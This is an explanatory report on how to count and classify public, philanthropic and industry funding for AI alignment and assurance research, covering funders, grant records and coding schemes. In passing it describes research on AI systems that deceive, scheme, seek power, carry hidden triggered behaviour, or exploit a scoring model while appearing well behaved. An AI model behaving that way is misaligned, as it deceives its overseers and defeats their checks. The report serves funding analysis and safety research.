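# Estimating public and philanthropic spending on AI alignment and AI assurance research

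## The two kinds of research and who pays for them

Governments, private donors and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems fund research on AI safety. Much of this research is either alignment research or assurance research. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It includes work on deception, scheming (a system covertly pursuing its own aims) and overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Assurance research studies how to show that an AI system performs dependably. It includes work on robustness (performing reliably under unusual conditions), formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and testing, as well as most of what governments label "trustworthy AI".

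A common view is that philanthropy pays for alignment research and governments pay for assurance research. Adding up spending figures isn't enough to check this, because specialists disagree about where the boundary between the two lies and each funder keeps its records differently.

### What the researchers do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs an international grant programme called the Alignment Project. AISI's announcement of the first awards, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes alignment research as work on building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system named Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate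 in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should leave less room for deception or hidden agendas.

Another award went to the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, with colleagues. They apply mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to AI systems in place of people. They model how a system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. They also study memory, since a designer can make an AI system remember or forget, which isn't possible when all the parties are human.

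Some of the clearest examples of assurance research come from the US military. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside researchers to develop technology for the armed forces, and its Assured Autonomy programme dealt with vehicles and other machines that learn from data. Formal safety guarantees for such machines lagged behind the rest of the technology because learned behaviour is unpredictable and engineers lack the mathematics to prove it correct (DARPA, 2020). Engineers traditionally followed strict development standards and then tested the finished product. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, that approach rests on the assumption that the machine stops learning once it is in use.

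DARPA's answer was "continual assurance". *ALES in Assured Autonomy*, a project page from SRI, a research institute that worked on the programme, defines this as providing a provisional assurance of safety and correct function at design time, then monitoring, updating and evaluating that assurance while the system runs and its surroundings change. SRI lists its own funding for the ALES project as $2.02 million. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes the software company's project under the same programme, which set out to build a framework for testing and verifying drones and other machines with learned controllers, and for catching anomalies in the environments where those machines operate.

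Civilian agencies also fund this kind of work. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds university research, called for proposals in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which the guarantee would hold, and show by simulation, prototype or experiment that it did. ExecutiveGov reported that one of the 11 projects NSF chose is a framework for reinforcement learning (training by reward) guided by a specification.

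### Why the line between them is disputed

Specialists disagree on whether keeping a drone on course and keeping a chatbot from deceiving its user are separate problems. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, treat assurance as part of alignment. They concede that no definition of alignment is universally accepted, and divide the field into four areas: learning from human feedback, learning under changed conditions, assurance, and governance. They define assurance as assessing whether a trained system is aligned, through methods such as safety evaluations, interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). They list robustness as one of the four properties that an aligned system should have.

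Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, start from safety as the larger whole and make alignment one part of it, beside robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety", which covers matters such as malicious use. They have a reason for the split, which they take from general risk analysis:

Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. Robustness research lowers vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and highly unusual events. Monitoring lowers exposure by helping operators spot problems early. Alignment reduces hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power.

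The choice between these schemes affects any count of spending. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme, Galois' work on drones counts as robustness and monitoring, not alignment. Under the scheme of Ji and colleagues, it counts at least partly as alignment, though the fit is loose because they want evidence that a system shares human intentions, while a flight controller needs only to fly safely. At its broadest, their scheme would make a government that funds only verification an alignment funder, and the common view about who pays for what would be false by definition. That view can be tested against spending data only under a narrower definition, closer to Hendrycks and Mazeika's.

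Funders' own descriptions mix the two kinds of research. On the website of its grant programme, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI includes in alignment the aim that AI "performs reliably in high-stakes environments", which is close to a definition of assurance. One of the programme's 60 awards went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose behaviour is designed to follow a known probability distribution. Predictable training is an assurance goal, but the team will also examine whether predictability lets them steer a model away from misaligned solutions, which is alignment research.

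NSF's call lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent. This is almost exactly what alignment researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its trainers never meant. NSF also invited methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, but it excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which Ji and colleagues count as part of robustness. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of grants on the forum LessWrong, interpreted NSF's synopsis as covering adversarial robustness and "maybe deceptive alignment". The exclusion appears further down, in the full programme description, so a reader who stops at the synopsis can easily misclassify the programme.

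*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, defines safety as not causing harm and robustness as staying reliable when conditions are poor. It describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. A system can reliably pursue the wrong goal, and a model's good intentions are of little use if they don't hold up on unfamiliar input. Some research therefore serves both purposes, notably interpretability, monitoring and evaluations. Such work belongs in an overlap category until an explicit rule assigns it.

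Researchers also disagree about whose intentions count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They say safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. The government label "trustworthy AI" covers both. The US standards agency, NIST, includes privacy, the management of harmful bias, reliability and security among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. A grant for trustworthy AI may therefore pay for a fairness study that neither a verification engineer nor a researcher who studies scheming would consider part of their field.

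### The payers

Public money comes originally from a government or an intergovernmental body, and philanthropic money comes originally from a private donor or a foundation that gives without commercial return. Who hands the money out does not matter. NSF's programme shows why money should be classified by its source. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which was to pass the money on to research projects seeking ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. The scientists who won awards applied to NSF and followed its rules, but the $5 million was still philanthropic money. It also paid for assurance, contrary to the common view.

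Public money for this research comes through three kinds of institution. Science agencies such as NSF and UK Research and Innovation choose among researchers' proposals, so relevant projects can appear in general computing programmes as well as in those with "safe" or "trustworthy" in the title. Defence agencies such as DARPA start from a military need and pay companies and institutes to meet it. National AI safety institutes are the newest of the three. Britain's gives grants and tests AI models with its own staff, and its Canadian and Australian counterparts are partners in the Alignment Project.

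Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder in the field, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of who gives what. The funder draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, joined it as a partner in the NSF programme. The digest also covers Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, which supports research to advance AI as well as research to make it safe.

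Other philanthropic bodies collect or direct someone else's money. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, received about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's parent organisation is closing it and setting up a successor with a full-time team. Because these bodies give to one another, the same dollar can appear in two lists.

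AI companies are a third source of funding. They employ safety researchers and sometimes give grants to outsiders, but they expect commercial benefit from safer products, so their spending falls outside a comparison of public and philanthropic money. They still need to be considered because Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back the Alignment Project alongside governments and foundations. The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify because it is a non-profit that expects to give on a large scale from 2026, but its wealth lies in a large stake in OpenAI.

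### The records they leave

Grant databases are the most useful record, because each entry normally gives a recipient, an amount and a short description. NSF's online award search holds thousands of entries, but estimating spending on one topic from them can require sorting grants by hand. NSF had published no overview of its spending on trustworthy AI, so for *Trust Issues*, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists searched the computing directorate's awards for AI-related keywords. They found about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, drew a random sample of 100 from each year, and sorted these by hand after reading their titles and abstracts. They warned that many decisions were judgement calls and that they would miss any research aim not mentioned in the abstract.

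An abstract may also name a partner. The abstract of an NSF award for a project that tests safety methods on small self-driving vehicles credits a partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to the copy on GrantEngine, a commercial site that republishes NSF awards.

Philanthropic databases are easier to search but less complete. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their grants, and most outside tallies start with these. But Coefficient Giving also makes unlisted grants, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not establish their total. The FTX Future Fund, which made AI safety grants in 2022, shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and its database survives only in archived copies. The Long-Term Future Fund has not posted a payout report for a long time.

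Budget documents and calls for proposals show what a funder plans to spend. NSF's 2023 call anticipated $20 million over two fiscal years, subject to the availability of funds, for projects lasting up to four years. Press releases come later and report what the funder decided, usually in round terms and with several years' money in one sum. NSF had planned about nine awards and $10 million a year, and it announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. The call, the press release and Open Philanthropy's $5 million entry all belong to a single programme, but someone who found them separately might take them for three separate funds.

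Annual accounts and tax returns show what an organisation spent in a year, including salaries and rent, but rarely break it down by research topic. They matter most for work that an institution does itself, which no grant database lists. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* used tax returns to compare total expenses with wages at two research non-profits. Expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. From these ratios, the post derived a rule of thumb that a researcher costs about twice their gross salary, though the gap between the ratios suggests that this conversion is rough.

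Defence research is described in the least detail. The U.S. Department of Defense's notice *Assured Autonomy* (May 2022) names the project's lead and sponsor and repeats the programme's goal. The quickest way to find out what one participant received is to check a contractor's own page, such as SRI's.

### The claim, and who wants it tested

"Philanthropy pays for alignment and government pays for assurance" can mean two things, and they can come apart. It may describe how each payer divides its own budget, or it may describe where each kind of research gets its money. Suppose, with invented figures, that the spending looked like this:

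| Source of money | Alignment | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | 80 | 20 |
| Public | 100 | 900 |

If philanthropy spent 100 units, 80% of them on alignment, and governments spent 1,000, 90% of them on assurance, the claim that philanthropy funds alignment and governments fund assurance would be right about how each divides its money. But governments would still supply 100 of the 180 units spent on alignment research, or 56%, so the claim would be wrong about who funds most of that research. Testing it requires estimates of how much each funder spends on alignment, on assurance and on research that overlaps both, since the overlap could change the result in either direction.

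Different readers need different parts of that table. A donor looking for gaps needs the column totals, because other funders may already support a field that one funder ignores. The forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* urged donors to act early, on the guess that new money would cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database meant to help with a more basic problem, which is that outsiders cannot tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter.

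Governments setting budgets look first at their own spending. The federation's analysts measured trustworthy AI as a share of NSF's AI grants because they thought a share would be more useful to a funder choosing its priorities. What other funders spend still matters to that choice. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on research in AI reliability and security recommended that Congress and agencies such as NSF fund neglected areas directly. Its respondents considered an area tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. For important areas that failed this test, such as AI supply chain security, the survey recommended larger and longer investment of a kind that usually only governments make.

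Critics question donors' influence over the field's direction. Roytburg and Miller trace much of AI safety's direction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it will do the most good and has made the risk of human extinction a priority. They describe what they call the distraction argument, that a focus on improbable catastrophes draws talent, funding and attention away from harms AI already does, often to marginalised groups, but they take no position on it. A funding table could show how much alignment research depends on a few donors, which is part of the critics' case. It could not show whether money was diverted from work on existing harms, because that depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with it.

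## Choosing which money to count

Coefficient Giving put $46 million, $63.6 million or $168 million into AI safety in 2024, depending on the source. These figures could all be correct because they count different things. The published totals for 2025 differ just as widely.

| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical safety, security and field-building | Outside tally of public listings |
|---|---|---|---|
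| 2024 | $46M | $168M | $63.6M |
| 2025 | $157M | $351M | $400M |

The figures for technical safety alone come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and those on the wider definition come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). On the wider definition, Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion for 2026. The outside tally for 2024 comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and the one for 2025 comes from a digest of AI safety funders.

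The choice of column also affects how fast the funder's spending seems to be growing. Technical safety spending grew 3.4 times from 2024 to 2025, while the wider total roughly doubled. Anyone who compares philanthropic with public money has to pick a column and find government figures that count the same things.

### Commitments and payments

A commitment is money promised for a project, and a disbursement is money paid out in a given year. An announced budget usually comes before both and can be a poor guide to either. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited technical proposals in 2025, gave an expected budget of roughly $40 million over five months. Technical giving for all of 2025 came to $157 million, and Coefficient Giving credits the call with helping to increase that giving.

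Disbursements are a more accurate measure than commitments, because researchers can't hire anyone with money they haven't received. The FTX Future Fund shows the risk of counting commitments. After its parent company filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* therefore excludes the fund's grants after 1 August and estimates its total at about $32 million, but warns that even this figure is too high if the fund failed to honour many of its earlier grants.

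Philanthropic databases seldom show individual payments. For example, Open Philanthropy made an award to the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*, the award was £2,410,953 over five years, or an estimated $3,112,969, depending on the exchange rate when each annual instalment fell due. The database combines the five payments in one entry, so an outsider can't work out the dollar amount of any of them.

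Funders' own wording doesn't help much in telling payments from commitments. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), the funder's chief executive, wrote that the technical team "spent" roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents and that the funder "committed" roughly $50 million to technical safety research in all. The following year's letter described what is evidently the same total, by then $46 million, as "giving". "Spent" therefore can't safely be read as meaning that the money had been paid out.

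For most philanthropies, outsiders can therefore build a yearly series only from commitments. Government budgets often show payments as well, but comparing government with philanthropic spending requires the same measure for both. So commitments should be the main series, with payments as a check where records exist.

Even a commitment can change after the funder records it. The Open Philanthropy database lists a grant of £845,790 (about $1,037,061 at the time of conversion) for ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for alignment work, with a note that the funder updated the amount in May 2025. The total for a given year may therefore depend on when the database was downloaded, so an estimate needs to give the download date.

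### Which year the money belongs to

Coefficient Giving reports by calendar year. The US government's fiscal year 2024 ran from October 2023 to September 2024, and the British government's financial year runs from April to March. When an agency publishes only annual totals, a rough conversion weights each fiscal year by the months that overlap:

US spending in calendar 2024 ≈ ¾ × fiscal 2024 + ¼ × fiscal 2025

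UK spending in calendar 2024 ≈ ¼ × 2023–24 + ¾ × 2024–25

Both formulas assume that money flows evenly through the year, but grants rarely do. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025 and about four times the monthly average for a year of $1 billion. Where grants have award dates, sorting them by date is better than using the funder's own year. Leaving every funder in its own fiscal year misaligns the columns by a few months. This has little effect on a six-year total, but it can put a large programme in the wrong year of a series.

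Multi-year awards cause bigger problems. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes the jumps in the funder's yearly totals to grants like this. Counting the whole award in 2021 adds $11 million to that year and nothing to later years, while spreading it evenly adds $2.2 million a year.

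Booking an award at once records when the funder made its decision and requires only one date. Spreading it over the years it covers better reflects what the recipient can spend each year and shows growth more accurately. In 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, received a renewal of $68 million over three years, which Coefficient Giving describes as more than double its previous four years of support. Epoch's average annual support therefore rises from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million. A series that books awards at once would show $68 million in 2026 and nothing in the next two years.

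Spreading an award properly requires its start and end dates, which many databases lack. The Ford Foundation's database includes them. For example, its *General support and core support for institutional strengthening*, a grant unrelated to AI, runs from October 2022 to September 2027, with $3 million approved in December 2022 and a $600,000 increase in August 2025. Counting the original $3 million at approval puts all of it in 2022, while spreading it evenly by month puts $150,000 in that year. Without such dates, an analyst has to assume a typical grant length, and every yearly figure then depends on that assumption.

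Spreading awards over their terms also moves money into and out of the period being estimated. Part of a three-year award made in 2025 belongs to 2026 and 2027, and part of a five-year award made in 2018 belongs to 2020 to 2022. An estimate for 2020 to 2025 that excludes the later years of recent awards but doesn't include the remaining years of older ones will be too low, and far too low when funding is rising quickly.

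### The Resolution grant

Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 to do alignment research, announced $160 million in funding from Coefficient Giving the following month. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet." Coefficient Giving reports the same amount without a breakdown.

Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Nearly a third of the announced $160 million may therefore never arrive, or may arrive years later. The base also includes a small budget for Resolution to give to other researchers and to shared services that the field relies on, which could be counted again in another list.

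Neither post says how long the money should last. For the sake of an example, suppose that it lasts three years, that Resolution receives the base in equal parts, and that it meets the conditions at the start of 2027. The possible entries, in millions of dollars, are:

| Treatment | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole award at approval | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Base at approval, conditional part once earned | 108 | 52 | 0 |
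| Base alone, spread over three years | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Base and conditional part, both spread | 36 | 62 | 62 |

The Resolution award adds between $36 million and $160 million to the 2026 total, depending on how it is counted. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025, more than 200 of them, totaled $157 million. Counting the Resolution award in full in 2026 therefore puts that year ahead of 2025 before any other grant is added. Funding will then appear to fall sharply in 2027 unless another award of that size is made, even if Resolution spends more in 2027 than it did in 2026.

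For a series of commitments, the most defensible treatment is to record the base at approval and the conditional part once it is earned. This requires no guess about the length of the award and leaves out money that the funder may not have to pay. However, funders may not announce when a recipient has met its conditions. Until they do, the $52 million belongs in the upper end of a range, not in the central figure.

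Redwood Research's award, like Resolution's, makes 2026 hard to interpret. Redwood, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Together with the Resolution and Epoch awards, that makes roughly $300 million in three multi-year grants, close to a third of a $1 billion annual total. Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned in a March 2026 letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by the time the organization had August's figures, it expected to almost triple that giving. Because the 2026 total is still a forecast, it should not be in the same row as totals for completed years.

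### Research, training and policy

Because the claim that philanthropy pays for alignment and governments pay for assurance is about research, it makes sense to count only research, but funders don't categorize their grants that way. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* lists three aims: helping society see what AI can do and what risks it poses, developing technical and policy safeguards, and investing in talent and institutions. Only some of the work under these aims is research on making AI systems safe.

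Open Philanthropy's grant lists mix money for research with money for training. The page for its AI programme, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, lists $1,557,000 for the running costs of Timaeus, an alignment research group, beside $140,382 for ML4Good's training bootcamps and $461,069 for Training for Good, which includes a fellowship in EU technology policy. Some training money is filed outside the AI programme. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2,381,609 awarded in May 2024 for MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and Open Philanthropy filed it under global catastrophic risks capacity building. The AI programme's list has a separate grant for MATS's research expenses, so filtering the database by that programme picks up the bootcamps but only part of the money for MATS.

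Some awards don't fit into a single category. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) copies an entry for a $28,675,000 grant made in September 2025, whose title covers both research and field-building. The grant equals 18% of the funder's technical giving for the year. Unless the recipient's budget shows how it divided the money, an estimate should count the whole grant in its high case and a stated fraction in its central case.

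There is a reasonable case for counting money spent on training researchers. Open Philanthropy's first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. By 2026 MATS reported that over 80% of its alumni were working full-time in AI safety and security. A total without this money would leave out part of what produced the research. But public spending on training should then be counted too, and governments train researchers on a large scale. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that in 2022 the British research funder UKRI announced £117 million for doctoral training centres in AI, with responsible and trustworthy AI as only one of several priority areas. A total that includes MATS but omits doctoral centres would overstate philanthropy's share of the spending.

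Policy work is easier to leave out because it produces laws, standards and advice and does not show that any system is aligned or dependable. Epoch's work is harder to classify. Measuring what models can do is research and can support safety testing, but Epoch also studies the economics of AI. Protecting AI companies' models from theft is also technical work, but it is neither alignment nor assurance as defined here. These all belong in a wider total, which an estimate can report separately from the research figure.

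### Why one funder's totals disagree

Coefficient Giving's own figures differ mostly because they cover different kinds of work. In 2024 the gap between its figures of $168 million and $46 million was $122 million, which went to security, field-building and perhaps other work that the funder includes in the portfolio. In 2025 the gap was $194 million. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a breakdown, and its wording doesn't make clear whether the total includes policy grants.

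The outside tally for 2024, $63.6 million, is harder to place. It is higher than the technical total by $17.6 million, probably because it takes in grants for training and for tracking AI progress. The grants that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts for 2023 include $6.9 million of general support for Epoch and $245,000 for a MATS programme. (By coincidence the same post puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2023 at $46 million, the amount that the funder later gave for technical safety in 2024. It is easy to quote one figure in support of the other, but they cover different years and different kinds of work.)

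The tally is also $104.4 million short of the wider total. Part of the shortfall must be capacity-building grants that the funder files elsewhere. Another part may be money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger explains that the database generally leaves out grants that the funder advises these donors to make. He says they accounted for about 15% of the money the funder raised or directed in 2024 across all causes. If the same share applied to AI, and if the $168 million includes their money, this would account for about $25 million. The funder probably also posted some 2024 grants too late for the tally, which dates from January 2025. Unlisted grants could account for some of the rest, but nobody outside the funder knows how much.

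For 2025, the outside figure of $400 million is higher than the funder's $351 million. The digest added up public listings for two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. Its total probably includes policy grants and some work on risks other than AI, enough to outweigh the grants that the funder doesn't list. The grant counts also suggest that the listings are incomplete. The digest found 226 grants in the two funds together, while Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 for technical safety alone. It's unlikely that fewer than 26 grants covered all the policy, training and other work, so either many grants are missing from the public lists or the lists combine several awards in one entry.

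No fixed correction can reconcile the outside tallies with the funder's own totals, because the tallies erred in opposite directions in successive years. The technical figures of $46 million and $157 million are the best starting point for estimating research spending. They still need to be sorted by category, since benchmarks made up about half of the 2024 amount and belong in the overlap category.

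### Salaries and computing

Grant lists leave out research that an institution does with its own staff. For example, Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at UK AISI, and members of the institute's alignment team. While they worked for the British government, their salaries were public spending on alignment that no grant database recorded. Now that a philanthropy pays them, the same kind of work appears as a $160 million grant. A count of grants alone would show a sharp rise in philanthropic alignment funding and no change in public funding, even though the government used to pay some of these researchers.

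The same thing happens within philanthropy. Several people who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient Giving left in 2025. Coefficient Giving considers research organisations such as Forethought and METR good places for such work, which it can sometimes support with grants. Research that it once paid its own staff to do can therefore appear later as a new grant.

The argument for counting only grants is that they come with amounts and descriptions, whereas in-house budgets usually have to be estimated. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated the budgets of safety teams at four AI companies, using its rule of thumb that a researcher costs twice their salary. Its estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, which it considered conservative because the companies probably spend far more on computing than non-profits do. A range that wide is acceptable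 if the estimate is reported on its own line. For public money, in-house spending has to be included somewhere, because testing by government staff is one of the safety institutes' main activities.

Donated computing needs a similar decision. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call invited requests for API credits, which pay for access to commercial AI models. When a foundation pays for the credits, the amount enters its grant total, but when a developer donates the same credits, no amount is recorded there. Leaving donations out therefore makes some projects look cheaper than they are. Valuing them at list price overstates their cost, because a cloud company with idle machines gives up much less than it charges. The best approach is to keep donated credits out of the cash total and show them separately, with the price used to value them.

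### Company grants and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project belongs in a third column for industry money, separate from public and philanthropic spending. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces the gift of $7.5 million, which will fund independent research on risks from misaligned AI. OpenAI sells AI models and needs this research to sell them safely, so it stands to benefit commercially. The gift could fairly be called philanthropy in other respects, since the recipients don't work for OpenAI and the company presents it as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories. Because the project's total, which UK AISI puts at £27 million, includes this gift, it is not all public money, even though a government body runs the programme.

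Counting industry money as philanthropy would distort the estimate more in some years than in others. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced $10 million for an AI Safety Fund to support new testing techniques. OpenAI separately announced $10 million in fast grants for technical safety research. Adding that $20 million to the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, by the outside count, would raise the philanthropic total considerably. The AI Safety Fund, like OpenAI's grants, should go in the industry column. If private donors contribute to such a fund, their share is philanthropic, but when the shares are unpublished the estimate should count the whole fund as industry money and note the uncertainty.

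The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest case. Because it holds so much OpenAI stock, research that makes AI products safer or more trusted could make the foundation richer, which is a reason to treat it as part of the industry. But if donors were classified by the origin of their fortunes, much of the field's philanthropy would count as industry money. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and Resolution expects a great deal of new philanthropy after Anthropic sells shares to the public.

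A better test is who decides on the grant and what the giver gets in return. By that test, the OpenAI Foundation's grants to outside researchers are philanthropic, and any grant to OpenAI itself is industry money. The foundation's dependence on a single AI developer is unusual enough to justify listing its grants on a separate line, so that readers can exclude them. This doesn't affect the totals for 2020 to 2025, because the outside digest records no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025, its first year in its present form. It will matter in 2026, for which the digest's forecast is about $250 million.

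### What an estimate should state

A reader who wants to compare two estimates of AI safety spending needs to know the following about each of them:

- Whether the amounts are announced budgets, commitments, payments or recipients' spending, and how the estimate handled sources that just say "spent".
- Whether years are calendar or fiscal, and the method of conversion.
- Whether multi-year awards appear in full at approval or spread over time, with the assumed length where the funder gives none.
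- Whether conditional money is in the central figure, in the upper end of the range or left out until the recipient earns it.
- Which activities count besides research, and what share of a mixed grant goes to research.
- Whether in-house work and donated computing are included, and at what price.
- Which column holds company grants, industry-backed funds and the OpenAI Foundation.
- Whether a funder's total includes money from other donors, unlisted grants and grants to other funders.
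- The date of each download, the exchange rates, and whether the estimate adjusts for inflation.

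## Sorting grants into alignment and assurance

Once analysts have chosen which money to count, a coder has to read each award and decide what category of work it paid for. The coder can categorize a project by the technique it studies or by the danger its researchers hope to reduce. The two rules give the same category for many grants, but different categories for some of the grants that matter most when comparing philanthropic and government spending.

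Formal verification grants can count as assurance or alignment, depending on whether they are sorted by technique or purpose. One team might prove that a drone's learned controller will never take the aircraft below a set altitude. Another might look for proofs that a very capable AI system can't act outside the limits its operators set, which is roughly the ambition of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. Both teams write a specification and try to prove that a machine meets it, so both do assurance research if grants are sorted by technique. If grants are sorted by purpose, the second team does alignment research, because it is worried about a system with aims of its own rather than a crash.

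The opposite mismatch can also occur. A company that trains a customer-service chatbot on human ratings is using a standard alignment technique, but its only goal may be to stop the chatbot from getting refund rules wrong.

Sorting grants only by the funder's purpose or only by the research technique can decide the result in advance. If coders go by purpose, nearly all the money from a foundation that fears a catastrophe from advanced AI counts as alignment, whatever the researchers do, because the foundation has much the same purpose in every grant. If they go by technique, a foundation's grant for proofs about superhuman systems looks the same as a military contract for testing drones, which hides a real difference between the funders.

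A workable compromise is to record both codes for each award and let the category depend on whether they agree:

| Technique | Danger: the system pursues the wrong goal | Danger: the system fails at the right goal |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback, oversight, work on deception | Alignment | Overlap |
| Verification, robustness, testing for faults | Overlap | Assurance |
| Interpretability, monitoring, evaluations | Overlap | Overlap |

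A grant's purpose code should come from the project's description, not the funder's mission. Coding by mission would make comparisons between funders circular, because the funder's identity would determine the category. It would also be hard to apply to the NSF programme on safe learning-enabled systems, where a foundation and a government agency with different concerns funded the same projects.

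This rule can put a lot of money in the overlap category, which would make the final estimate a wide range. But the width reflects a real disagreement about what the work is for, and a reader who prefers one of the two rules can move the money accordingly.

### What the existing taxonomies do

Researchers have classified AI safety work in several ways, and someone coding grants could borrow one of their schemes. But the schemes differ on the same topics that are hard to sort into alignment or assurance.

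Hendrycks and Mazeika sort 12 safety research problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness includes adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs that an attacker designs to cause mistakes). Monitoring includes interpretability, which they call transparency. Evaluations have no entry of their own, although the search for hidden behaviour that a secret instruction can trigger, also under monitoring, comes close. Alignment contains honesty, power aversion and two problems concerned with moral values.

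Hendrycks and Mazeika's headings follow technique more than purpose. They include adversarial robustness because, they argue, developers may in future train one AI system to earn high scores from another that stands in for human values. If the scoring system has weaknesses, the system in training will learn to exploit them and will look well behaved while doing something else. They compare the system in training to an attacker who knows every flaw in its target. On this account, research on resisting attacks protects against a system with the wrong goal, so it serves alignment despite being listed under robustness. Conversely, honesty is listed under alignment, but one of the methods they suggest is analysing a model's internal representations, which is interpretability.

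Ji and colleagues' alignment scheme counts interpretability, evaluations and red teaming as assurance, but it puts adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them) in the part on learning under changed conditions. They point out that red teaming is a key component of adversarial training, so a red-teaming grant could reasonably go in either part. A coder could treat assurance as a category separate from alignment, but that would move interpretability out of alignment, including work whose sole purpose is to catch a deceptive model.

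*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorts research papers using a method that would transfer easily to grants. It covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five AI companies and six American universities. OpenAI's language model o3-mini read each title and abstract, assigned the paper to one of eight clusters and gave a reason. The clusters are testing and evaluation, alignment, post-deployment risks, ethics and bias, agentic safety, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security.

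This scheme gives interpretability and evaluations separate clusters but splits robustness, putting resistance to attackers under privacy and security and resistance to minor changes in the input under testing. The alignment cluster includes deception and power-seeking, but also making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which covers a good deal of ordinary product improvement.

An older scheme, in *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), divides the technical field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness, and assurance, which here means monitoring, understanding and controlling a system in operation. The paper therefore classifies interruptibility (whether people can stop a system) as assurance, though most alignment researchers would consider it part of their own field.

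| Scheme | Interpretability | Evaluations | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Monitoring | No entry | Robustness |
| Ji and colleagues | Assurance, within alignment | Assurance, within alignment | Changed conditions, within alignment |
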